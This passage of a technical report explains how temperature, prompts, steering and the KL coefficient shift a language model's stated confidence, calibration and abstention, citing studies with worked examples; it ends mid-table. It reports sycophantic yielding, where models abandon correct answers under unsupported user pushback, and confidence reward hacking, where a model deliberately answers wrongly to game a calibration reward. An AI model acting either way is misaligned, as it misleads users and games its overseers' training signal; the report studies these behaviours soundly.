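# How inference-time settings change a language model's confidence and self-doubt

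## What a model's confidence and self-doubt are, and how they are measured

Inference-time settings are controls that act on a language model while it produces text, after training has fixed its weights (the numbers that determine its output). Examples include a developer's standing instructions for a chatbot and a user's choice of a longer "thinking" mode. Other settings require direct access to the model's internal computation. Several inference-time settings change how certain the model's answers sound, how often it declines to answer and how readily it drops an answer when a user objects.

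Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a wrong answer to a high-stakes question, such as a medical one, usually does more harm than a refusal. A setting that added doubt to the wrong answers would therefore be useful, but one that added the same doubt to every answer would mostly make the model more tiresome to read. Nobody can tell from a single reply which of these a setting does.

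### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software running the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Temperature, the best-known setting, rescales the logits before the draw. Raising it shifts probability from the most probable tokens to less probable ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

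These numbers describe which token is likely to come next, so they don't measure confidence in the ordinary sense. The next token in a popular misquotation, for example, can be very probable. *Certainty robustness* (2026), a study of how models respond when someone challenges their answers, likewise says that a high token probability marks what is plausible given the training data and doesn't guarantee truth. Researchers therefore have to choose what to treat as confidence.

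### Four signs of confidence

Token probability is the most direct measure of confidence. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is one letter, so confidence is the probability of that letter. *I-CALM* (2026) measures the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini this way. Longer answers are harder to measure because the probability of a whole sentence shrinks with every token, so a long correct answer can score below a short wrong one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several ways to handle this, including adjusting the likelihood for length, but their results do not always agree.

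Stated confidence, also called verbalized or verbal confidence, is the probability of being correct that the model reports in its output. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) measures it by showing the model a question with its own full response and prompting for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100. Kumaran and colleagues instead offered ten ordered phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

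Hedging is wording that expresses uncertainty without a number, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". It is the form most users see, and it is the hardest of the four to score because readers assign different probabilities to a word like "probably".

Agreement across repeated samples measures confidence without relying on self-report. The experimenter asks the model the same question many times and counts how often the most common answer appears. *Certainty robustness* explains that independent attempts should converge on a correct answer if the model can find one, while errors scatter. But errors can also converge, because a misconception that is common in the training data can produce the same wrong answer every time.

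Another measure, P(True), combines two of these. The experimenter shows the model its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". The result is a token probability taken from a judgement about the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* traces the method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and "False", with and without a leading space or capitals, because a model may split its probability among them.

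These signs of confidence can differ widely for the same model on a single question. Kumaran and colleagues used questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with four options including Sugeno (correct) and Tanaka (a plausible decoy). In an example with invented figures, a model might pick Sugeno with a probability of 0.55 on the token for that option's number, then report 90% confidence when asked. Its answer might contain no hedge. If the experimenter then removed the options, let the model reason first and repeated the question ten times, the model might answer Sugeno four times, Tanaka three times and other names three times.

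If the answer is a single token and the software samples at temperature 1, agreement across many samples estimates the answer's token probability. The two measures can differ when the model writes reasoning first, because each sample then conditions its answer on a different text, or when one answer can be worded in many ways. Stated confidence is itself generated text, so it need not match the answer's token probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes a first-order account, in which the stated number only reflects the token probabilities behind the answer, from a second-order account, in which the model evaluates, partly separately, how well the answer fits the question. The results of Kumaran and colleagues give some support to the second-order account. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen 80B, stated confidence helped predict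 when the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probability.

### Two behaviours of self-doubt

In this report, "self-doubt" describes a model's behaviour and assumes nothing about feelings. The first such behaviour is abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know" or choosing an option that means "none of these". The model in the invented example might well choose "none of these" despite having reported 90% confidence. A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers.

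The other behaviour is revision, which can be a virtue or a fault. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate the two cases with a two-turn test. The model answers a question alone. Then a message arrives that either disagrees without adding information ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?") or supplies a relevant reference note. Two rates follow:

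- Unsupported yielding: among the questions the model first got right, the share on which its answer is wrong after the message that only disagrees.
- Rational updating: among the questions the model first got wrong, the share on which its answer is right after the message with evidence.

One rate is a share of the model's correct answers and the other is a share of its wrong answers, so one does not determine the other. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1%, but the two models corrected similar shares of their wrong answers when they received a note (60.7% and 53.7%). A plain count of changed answers would not show that the models differed mainly in how often they gave up correct answers.

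The test has two limits. The pressure message also named a particular wrong answer, which is a stronger push than disagreement alone. The notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted every note would score perfectly on rational updating. Ma and colleagues did vary the source of the notes. When they presented the same note as the user's own claim, average updating fell in all four models they tested, for example from 59.8% to 44.7% in Gemma-3-4B.

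### Three scores and ten answers

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which a model assigns 70%, about 70% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

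ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and conf(b) is the bin's average confidence. A lower value is better. The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the score the most.

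AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*). A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

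Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 70%. Three of the first five are right, and two of the second five. The model is overconfident by 30 percentage points in both groups, so ECE is 0.30. There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the same confidence in 12 and the lower confidence in 4. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

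Suppose a new system prompt makes the model lower every confidence figure by 30 points, to 60% and 40%. Confidence now matches accuracy in both groups, so ECE drops to zero. AUROC stays at 0.60 because the order of the answers by confidence has not changed. The table adds two other outcomes for the same ten answers.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 90% on five (three right), 70% on five (two right) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
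| Every figure lowered by 30 points | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 50% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% on the five right answers, 70% on the five wrong ones | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The bottom row has the worst ECE in the table but is the most useful, because a developer could show only the answers above 80% and never show an error. No cut-off achieves this with the lowered figures, where two in five answers are wrong even in the more confident group. A model that reports 50% on every answer gets a perfect ECE if it is right half the time, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An improvement in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a setting has made a model's doubt track its errors.

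The second row has a Brier score of 0.24 even though its ECE is zero. Under sampling, a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so "how likely is this answer to be right?" and "how often does the model get this question right?" are separate questions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that the expected Brier score against single answers equals the Brier score against the model's long-run success rate plus the variance of correctness from run to run. For a question the model gets right in 60% of runs, that variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A confidence of 60% would match the success rate exactly but still have an expected Brier score of 0.24 against single answers.

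The remaining 0.24 in the table has two possible causes, which only repeated runs can distinguish. The model may succeed six times in ten on each question in the upper group and four times in ten on each in the lower group, in which case the remaining error is due to chance. Or it may always get the same three of the upper five right and always miss the other two, while its confidence fails to distinguish them.

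### The signs do not rank the same way everywhere

No measure of confidence is clearly the best, so experiments cannot rely on just one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three measures on GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 questions from each benchmark. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, agreement across samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to answer. Its area under the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate as the model answers more of the questions, was 0.30 against 0.44 for agreement (lower is better). With only 50 questions, the margins of error are wide enough to cover all these differences. On AIME, a mathematics competition where the model's accuracy was near zero, stated confidence was nearly useless because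 only 3 of the 50 problems yielded a readable number, and those averaged 92%.

The calibration of P(True) also varies between models. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* found that P(True) had a lower ECE than average token likelihood for Microsoft's small model Phi-2 (0.080 against 0.134 with one prompt) but a much higher one for Qwen-1.5B (0.275 against 0.119).

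*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement was the most informative single signal across 30 experimental conditions on open-weight models. Agreement separated questions with different success rates about twice as well as stated confidence did, a property called resolution, but required roughly ten times as much computation.

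Models also contain information that their stated confidence does not convey. Researchers can read some of it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a quantity from a model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce its output. Training a probe does not change the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a paper on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, cites earlier work by Cacioli in which probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on items where stated confidence was near chance. This gives some reason to hope that a setting could improve stated confidence by using information already in the activations.

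Studies disagree about which sign of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* notes that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated scores better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probability better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) preferred agreement. Its own experiments show that which sign performs best can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

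### The settings and who can turn them

The settings act at different points in the computation, which largely determines who has access to them.

| Setting | Part of the computation it touches | Who can turn it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, or a request to express doubt | Input | Developer; a user can put the request in a message |
| Reasoning length | Input to the final answer, through the text the model writes first | Developer; user where the product offers a choice; holder of the weights |
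| Activation steering | Activations | Holder of the weights |
| Sampling temperature | Output distribution | Holder of the weights; developer on some interfaces |
| KL strength at decoding time | Output distribution | Holder of the weights |
| Abstention threshold in the prompt | Input, as a decision rule in words | User or developer |
| Abstention threshold outside the model | Decision rule | Developer |

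Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations during generation. Researchers derive this direction by contrasting the model's activations in two conditions. An abstention threshold is the confidence below which the system declines to answer. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a refusal.

Unlike the other settings, the KL coefficient is normally set during training. When a company trains a model on human preferences, a penalty keeps the model's output distribution close to that of a reference model, usually the version before this training. The coefficient sets the strength of that penalty, and its effect is already in the model's weights by the time anyone uses the model. Software can make a similar adjustment at decoding time by running the trained model and the reference model side by side and blending their next-token distributions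 in adjustable proportions. This requires access to both models and their full distributions, which ordinary customers don't have.

Developers can mostly no longer set the temperature on the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities. For the rest of the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and log-probability parameters unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and warns that some values return an error. In July Google (2026) deprecated temperature in its Gemini interface, and its migration guide tells developers to remove the parameter when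 they move to Gemini 4. Google's explanation, given in connection with the Gemini 3 models, is that the model "manages its own sampling". All three companies still let developers adjust how much the model reasons.

GPT-6 Astra does not provide log probabilities, so outsiders cannot read its token probabilities or P(True). They have to rely on its stated confidence, hedging and repeated samples. Varying temperature over a wide range, blending distributions or steering activations requires an open model, and much of the published evidence on those settings comes from small models.

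### Five tests for control

A model's wording and its expected calibration error (ECE) are easy to change. Five tests help distinguish real control over confidence from surface effects.

1. The response grows with the setting. A small turn of the dial should produce a small change and a larger turn a larger one, and reversing the dial should reverse the effect. Kumaran and colleagues built their steering experiment on Gemma 3 27B this way, pushing the activations towards high confidence at several strengths and towards low confidence at the same strengths. Abstention fell in the one direction and rose in the other. An effect that appears at a single extreme value may only mean that the intervention has damaged the model.

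2. Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than before. AUROC has to rise, and accuracy needs reporting next to it, because a setting that changes which answers are right can move AUROC without improving the model's assessment of any of them.

3. Behaviour follows the words. A model whose stated confidence drops from 90% to 50% should also abstain more often when it has the option. This can hold even when the words are a poor guide to the truth: in the four models of Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence predicted abstention although it separated right from wrong less well than token probability did.

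4. The model revises for evidence and not for pressure. A useful increase in doubt raises rational updating and leaves unsupported yielding where it was, or lowers it. If both rates rise, the model has become more pliable, and if both fall, more stubborn. Ma and colleagues found that methods for reducing unsupported yielding often reduced rational updating as well, so neither rate means much on its own.

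5. The effect survives new wording and new data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that stated confidence depends on the format of the request, so an improvement that shows up on a 0-to-100 scale and vanishes with ten verbal categories belongs to the scale. The choice of questions can matter even more. In the baseline tests of Ma and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B gave up 20% of its correct answers under pressure on mathematical word problems and 96% on a fact-verification set.

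## Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature is a positive number, T. Before each draw the software divides every logit by T and then applies the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is the probability of drawing that token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

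| T | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

At T = 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and by convention a setting of 0 means greedy decoding. As T rises without limit, all tokens approach the same probability. The text becomes incoherent long before then, because vocabularies hold many thousands of tokens and nearly all of them would be nonsense at any given point in a sentence.

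Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of tokens by probability. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), where z_i and z_j are their logits and T is the temperature, so the token with the larger logit is more probable at any positive temperature. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, conclude that temperature can only flatten or sharpen the preferences a model already has.

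This applies to one token at a time, after a given prefix (the text so far), but temperature can change the ranking of complete answers. Suppose an answer can begin with X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4). After X the model has two possible endings, with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, and after Y it has only one. At T = 1 the most likely complete answer is the one beginning with Y, at 0.40, while the more likely of the two X answers has a probability of 0.31. At T = 0.5 that X answer becomes the most likely, at 0.36, and the Y answer falls to 0.31. Greedy decoding always produces that X answer. When a model reasons at length before answering, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, so its effect on the final answer is hard to predict from the formula alone.

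### Choosing a number to write

A model's stated confidence is text, so the software samples it like any other text. Suppose a model has finished its answer and is about to state its confidence as a number, with a probability of 0.7 for "90", 0.2 for "80" and 0.1 for "50".

| T | "90" | "80" | "50" | Average figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 88.5 |
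| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.279 | 0.198 | 79.3 |
| Very high | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 73.3 |

With greedy decoding, the model always writes 90. Raising the temperature pulls its average stated confidence down towards 73.3, the mean of the three numbers when each is equally likely, regardless of the model's accuracy. This improves calibration if the model is right 75% of the time but worsens it if the model is right 95% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, no temperature brings the average low enough.

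Temperature can also affect discrimination. Suppose the probabilities above apply when the model's answer is right, and that when the answer is wrong they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Greedy decoding produces 90 in both cases, so AUROC is 0.50. Sampling captures part of the difference, with an AUROC of 0.63 at T = 0.5 and 0.61 at T = 1. At T = 2, AUROC falls to 0.56 because the extra randomness obscures the difference. A developer who can read the token probabilities doesn't need to sample. The probability-weighted average is 84 for the right answers and 79 for the wrong ones, which separates the two groups perfectly in this example.

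Baldelli and colleagues ran a related experiment on random numbers rather than confidence. They asked 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to output one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a given mean. They tried seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts, then compared the results with those of the same models after two variants of fine-tuning (further training) on similar requests.

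Baldelli and colleagues measure error as the average gap between the sorted draws and where the target distribution would put them, relative to the target's width. For Qwen3-14B, raising T from 1 to 3 reduced the error from 0.246 to 0.209, while the two fine-tuned versions reached 0.097 and 0.116 at T = 1. But at T = 3, no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time. Even when the models without fine-tuning used the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, both fine-tuned versions did better for ten of the 12 models. When a model favors the wrong numbers, the fix is mostly to change its preferences, which temperature doesn't do.

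Temperature has a similar effect when models express uncertainty in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could put someone else's prediction into words, at temperatures from 0 to 0.9. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 and seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 100 simulated probability estimates for an event, such as a flood, and had to pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A separate task used seven phrases for how certain the prediction was.

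Higher temperature made the models considerably less likely to repeat the same phrase for the same input, and it slightly raised their calibration score. That score measures something close to discrimination, meaning whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, and it also penalises a model for leaving some of the seven phrases unused. Higher temperature tends to bring rare phrases into use, so part of the small gain may come from avoiding that penalty. The loss of consistency probably matters more than the gain to a reader who asks the same question twice and sees "likely" become "very likely".

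### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling uses the same division to calibrate the model's confidence. A researcher collects questions with known answers, records the model's logits for the answer options, and finds the value of T that makes the resulting probabilities best fit the outcomes, usually by minimizing the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct option. The researcher then divides the logits by that T when measuring the model's confidence on new questions. The researcher doesn't sample tokens from the rescaled probabilities, so the model's answers stay the same.

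A fitted temperature above 1 means that the raw probabilities were too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues fitted 4.1 to GPT-4o for their abstention experiments, and a study of how models change their minds fitted 3.3 to Gemma 3 12B. With two options, a raw probability of 99% corresponds to a logit gap of 4.6. Dividing that gap by 4.1 lowers the probability to 75%, and dividing it by 3.3 lowers it to 80%. A temperature of 4.1 would probably be too high for sampling, since most of the models that Baldelli and colleagues tested could hardly produce a valid number at T = 3.

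Sarfati and colleagues note that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves the order of the answers by confidence. This is strictly true when each answer has a single score, as with a true-or-false judgement. With four options, the order can change a little. Suppose a model gives its top answer 73% on one question and puts the other 27% on one option. On another question, it gives its top answer 87% and splits the rest evenly among the other three options. Scaling with T = 2 turns the 73% into 62% and the 87% into 60%, so the model is now more confident in the first answer.

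Temperature scaling also depends on the raw probabilities carrying some information about correctness. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 open models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the answer letter as confidence. Many instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) consistently put nearly all the probability on one letter. The gpt-oss and Magistral reasoning models did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability more widely. Müller and colleagues argue that temperature scaling cannot fix this, because rescaling the scores cannot restore information they have lost.

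That argument is right about scores that have lost the information, but probabilities near 1 may still contain it. With two options, 99% and 99.99% look almost the same, yet the logit gaps behind them are 4.6 and 9.2. Dividing both gaps by 4.1 gives probabilities of 75% and 90%. If answers at 99.99% are right more often than answers at 99%, scaling recovers a useful difference. If they aren't, the confidence is equally useless at every value of T. Measuring the AUROC of the raw scores would test this, but Müller and colleagues reported AUROC only for completeness and judged the methods by calibration.

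### Ten temperatures on the same forecasting questions

Sarfati and colleagues ran a temperature sweep on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developer trained further to forecast events. They gave it 296 questions about the news. Each answer was a few words long and came with a stated probability of being correct. They sampled ten answers per question at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, for 29,600 answers in all. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the real outcome.

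Up to about T = 1.6, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 37% and average stated confidence stayed near 50%. As T rose from 0.2 to 2.0, agreement across a question's ten samples fell steadily from 66% to 30%, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50. Above T = 1.6, the model began to produce malformed output. At T = 2.0, the software could extract an answer from only 92% of the samples, and accuracy had fallen to 33%.

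The answers varied widely as temperature rose, but accuracy did not fall. A higher temperature makes the right answer less likely on questions where it is the model's most probable answer, but can make it more likely on questions where a common wrong answer is more probable. In this temperature range, the gains and losses apparently cancelled out.

Average stated confidence could stay flat at 50% either because temperature barely affects it or because higher temperatures make it random, since figures spread evenly from 0 to 100 also average 50. The rest of the data favours the first explanation. About 22% of the answers had a stated confidence above 90%, and about 72% of those were right, with much the same pattern at T = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. If the figures were random, only about 10% of the answers would have been in that group, and they would have been no more accurate than average.

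The model was therefore overconfident at every temperature. Its ECE stayed between 0.11 and 0.15, and the lowest value, 0.107 at T = 1.6, is only slightly better than the 0.118 at T = 0.8. Sarfati and colleagues did not report AUROC for each temperature, so the sweep doesn't show whether temperature affected how well stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The sweep also covers only one small model trained for one task.

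A larger model in the same family stated almost the same confidence whether or not it reasoned first. If the 8B model behaves similarly, its stated confidence depends mostly on the question and little on the sampled reasoning, which would explain why changing the sampling has so little effect.

### Why agreement responds and stated confidence hardly does

Temperature changes the probability of each answer, which directly affects how many samples agree. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, about 70% of samples give the first answer at T = 1, about 84% at T = 0.5 and about 60% at T = 2. Stated confidence usually moves less, because a model often puts nearly all its probability on one figure and the alternatives tend to be close to it. With 0.97 on "90" and 0.03 on "80", the average figure falls only from 89.7 at T = 1 to 88.5 at T = 2.

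A token's probability doesn't depend on the sampling temperature when a researcher computes it from the original logits for a fixed preceding text. But some software divides the logits by the temperature before computing the probabilities it reports, so the same model looks less confident at a higher temperature.

In the forecasting sweep, agreement was 29 points above the accuracy of the individual answers at T = 0.2 and 3 points below it at T = 2.0. The comparison is rough, because the most common answer may be right more often than a single sample. But it suggests that a developer could make agreement look overconfident, well calibrated or slightly underconfident on the same questions by changing the temperature.

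Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested models that judge which of two responses to a request is better. They measured a model's confidence by how often its repeated verdicts agreed, and varied the temperature between 0 and 1.5. Calibration was worst at T = 0. For most models, it was best at 0.7 and slowly deteriorated at higher temperatures.

Calibration is poor at temperature 0 because every sample gives the same verdict. Agreement is therefore 100% on every question, and a judge that is right 65% of the time has an ECE of 0.35. A moderate temperature lets the samples disagree on close calls, but too high a temperature makes them disagree on easy ones as well.

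Even the best setting left large errors. With ten samples at T = 0.7, on pairs where only one response was correct, agreement had an ECE of 0.208 for a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters and 0.145 for a Qwen judge with 32 billion. Stated confidence had a lower ECE for both, at 0.131 and 0.108 respectively. On a separate test set, Radharapu and colleagues found that the Llama judges were overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident when confidence was measured by agreement. A higher temperature would lower agreement in the Llama judges, but the Qwen judges need higher agreement, so one temperature cannot suit both.

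Müller and colleagues judged agreement more favourably. In their main comparison, on science and mathematics questions with long written answers, it was the only one of four methods that gave well-calibrated confidence, while stated confidence and P(True) clustered near the top of the scale. They drew ten samples per prompt at a fixed temperature. Their result therefore shows that agreement can be well calibrated at one temperature, and the judge experiments give good reason to check it again at any other. On commercial models that don't accept a custom temperature, developers have to measure agreement at the temperature the vendor has chosen.

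Temperature can slightly affect stated confidence too. Yang and colleagues tested three open models at the temperature their developers recommend and at roughly half and a quarter of it. They asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, then compared the stated probability with the model's success rate over 100 attempts. No model's average accuracy changed by more than 1.2 points on trivia, school mathematics or general exam questions. The Brier scores of stated confidence (lower is better) were also mostly steady, as the table shows.

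| Model and questions | Recommended T | Half | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning, trivia | 0.246 | 0.257 | 0.261 |
| gpt-oss-20b, trivia | 0.120 | 0.163 | 0.186 |
| gpt-oss-20b, general exams | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

The clear exception is gpt-oss-20b on trivia, where the score got about 50% worse when the temperature dropped from 1.0 to 0.25. Some of this comes from a change in the model's success rate on each question, which its stated confidence is scored against. At a lower temperature, the model tends to give the same answer every time, so its success rate on a question moves towards 0% or 100%, and a stated confidence of 60% that used to be about right is now far off. This shift also hurts a baseline that picks its confidence at random, but the baseline's score worsened only from 0.264 to 0.289, so the model's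 stated confidence may have become less accurate too.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable but doesn't correct its errors. It also removes the variation needed for agreement between answers to be meaningful, so the errors look like settled answers.

### Refusals and objections

Temperature acts through the softmax, so it also changes how often a model abstains. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.1 and an answer has 0.9, greedy decoding never abstains, while sampling abstains on 10% of runs at T = 1 and 25% at T = 2. The extra abstentions replace right and wrong answers at the same rate unless the model already gives "I don't know" a higher probability when it is wrong.

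The temperature experiments by Sarfati, Yang, Radharapu, Baldelli, Cerda-Mardini and their colleagues did not include a follow-up message from a user who objects. They therefore don't show whether temperature affects a model's tendency to give in to unsupported objections or to revise its answer when an objection gives it good reason to.

The formula predicts the effect of temperature in the simplest case, where the model's next token decides whether it keeps its answer or switches. A model that keeps its answer with a probability of 0.8 at T = 1 would keep it 94% of the time at T = 0.5 and 67% of the time at T = 2. A model that switches with a probability of 0.8 at T = 1 would switch less often at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature would push both models towards an even chance of switching, whether or not the user had offered good evidence, so it would not improve their judgement.

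An experiment on how temperature affects a model's response to objections would need a control. At any temperature above 0, a model may change its answer simply because the software samples again, so researchers would have to compare its replies to an objection with its replies to a neutral request to answer again. Otherwise, sampling noise at high temperatures would look like the model giving in to pressure.

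## The KL coefficient, in training and at decoding time

Temperature takes effect while a model generates text, but developers choose the KL coefficient, written β, before they train the model on human preferences.

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers. That starting model also serves as the reference model, which the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, then scores new responses, and training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

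average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses y that the trained model gives to a request x. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward, and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this solution.

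Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce a confident or a hedged phrasing of an answer, and the reward is higher by 1 for the confident phrasing. The odds of the confident phrasing are then exp(1/β) to 1.

| β | Odds of the confident phrasing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 to 1 | 98% |

Correctness enters this formula only through the reward. A smaller β amplifies differences in reward, so its effect on humility depends on how the reward scores confident and hedged phrasing. If confident phrasing scores higher by the same amount on right and wrong answers, a smaller β removes hedges from both. If confident phrasing scores 1 higher on right answers, hedged phrasing scores 1 higher on wrong ones, and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, β = 0.25 gives confident phrasing on 98% of right answers and 2% of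 wrong ones.

### What the reward favours

Ordinary reward models have favoured confident responses whether or not the confidence was warranted. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took better and worse responses from a reward-model benchmark and attached random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in that score, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B consistently favoured the copy with the high one, even for the worse responses. Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model that can also act as a reward model, showed the same bias.

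Leng and colleagues then trained a reward model to favour high confidence scores on better responses and low ones on worse responses. Compared with ordinary preference training, using this reward model to train Llama3-8B lowered ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are 2024 results on small models, but they show that at least part of the problem comes from the reward.

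A reward can also score stated confidence directly. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses such rewards. One gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when c equals p.

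To see what β does under this reward, suppose the reference model states 90% on four answers in five and 50% on the rest, regardless of the question. Suppose also that the model can distinguish questions it gets right 90% of the time from questions it gets right half the time. The solution above then gives these probabilities of stating 90%:

| β | Questions it gets right 90% of the time | Questions it gets right 50% of the time |
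|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 14% |

With this reward, a weaker penalty makes stated confidence track accuracy better. Without the "1" in the reward for right answers, a model could earn the maximum reward of zero by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they found selective cases of it on practical datasets.

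The quality of the reward model also affects how low β can safely be set. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but a 70-billion-parameter one was more robust. Scores on one benchmark kept improving down to the lowest β. GPT-4 judged that benchmark, and the reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the gain may be weak evidence of better quality in general.

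### Confidence before and after preference training

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference training. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) rose by 0.093, while accuracy fell by only 0.005.

| Model | Rise in overconfidence | Fitted temperature, before → after | Change in ECE after temperature scaling | Change in AUROC |
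|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.078 | 2.19 → 3.57 | −0.006 | −0.015 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.135 | 1.49 → 2.66 | −0.004 | −0.008 |
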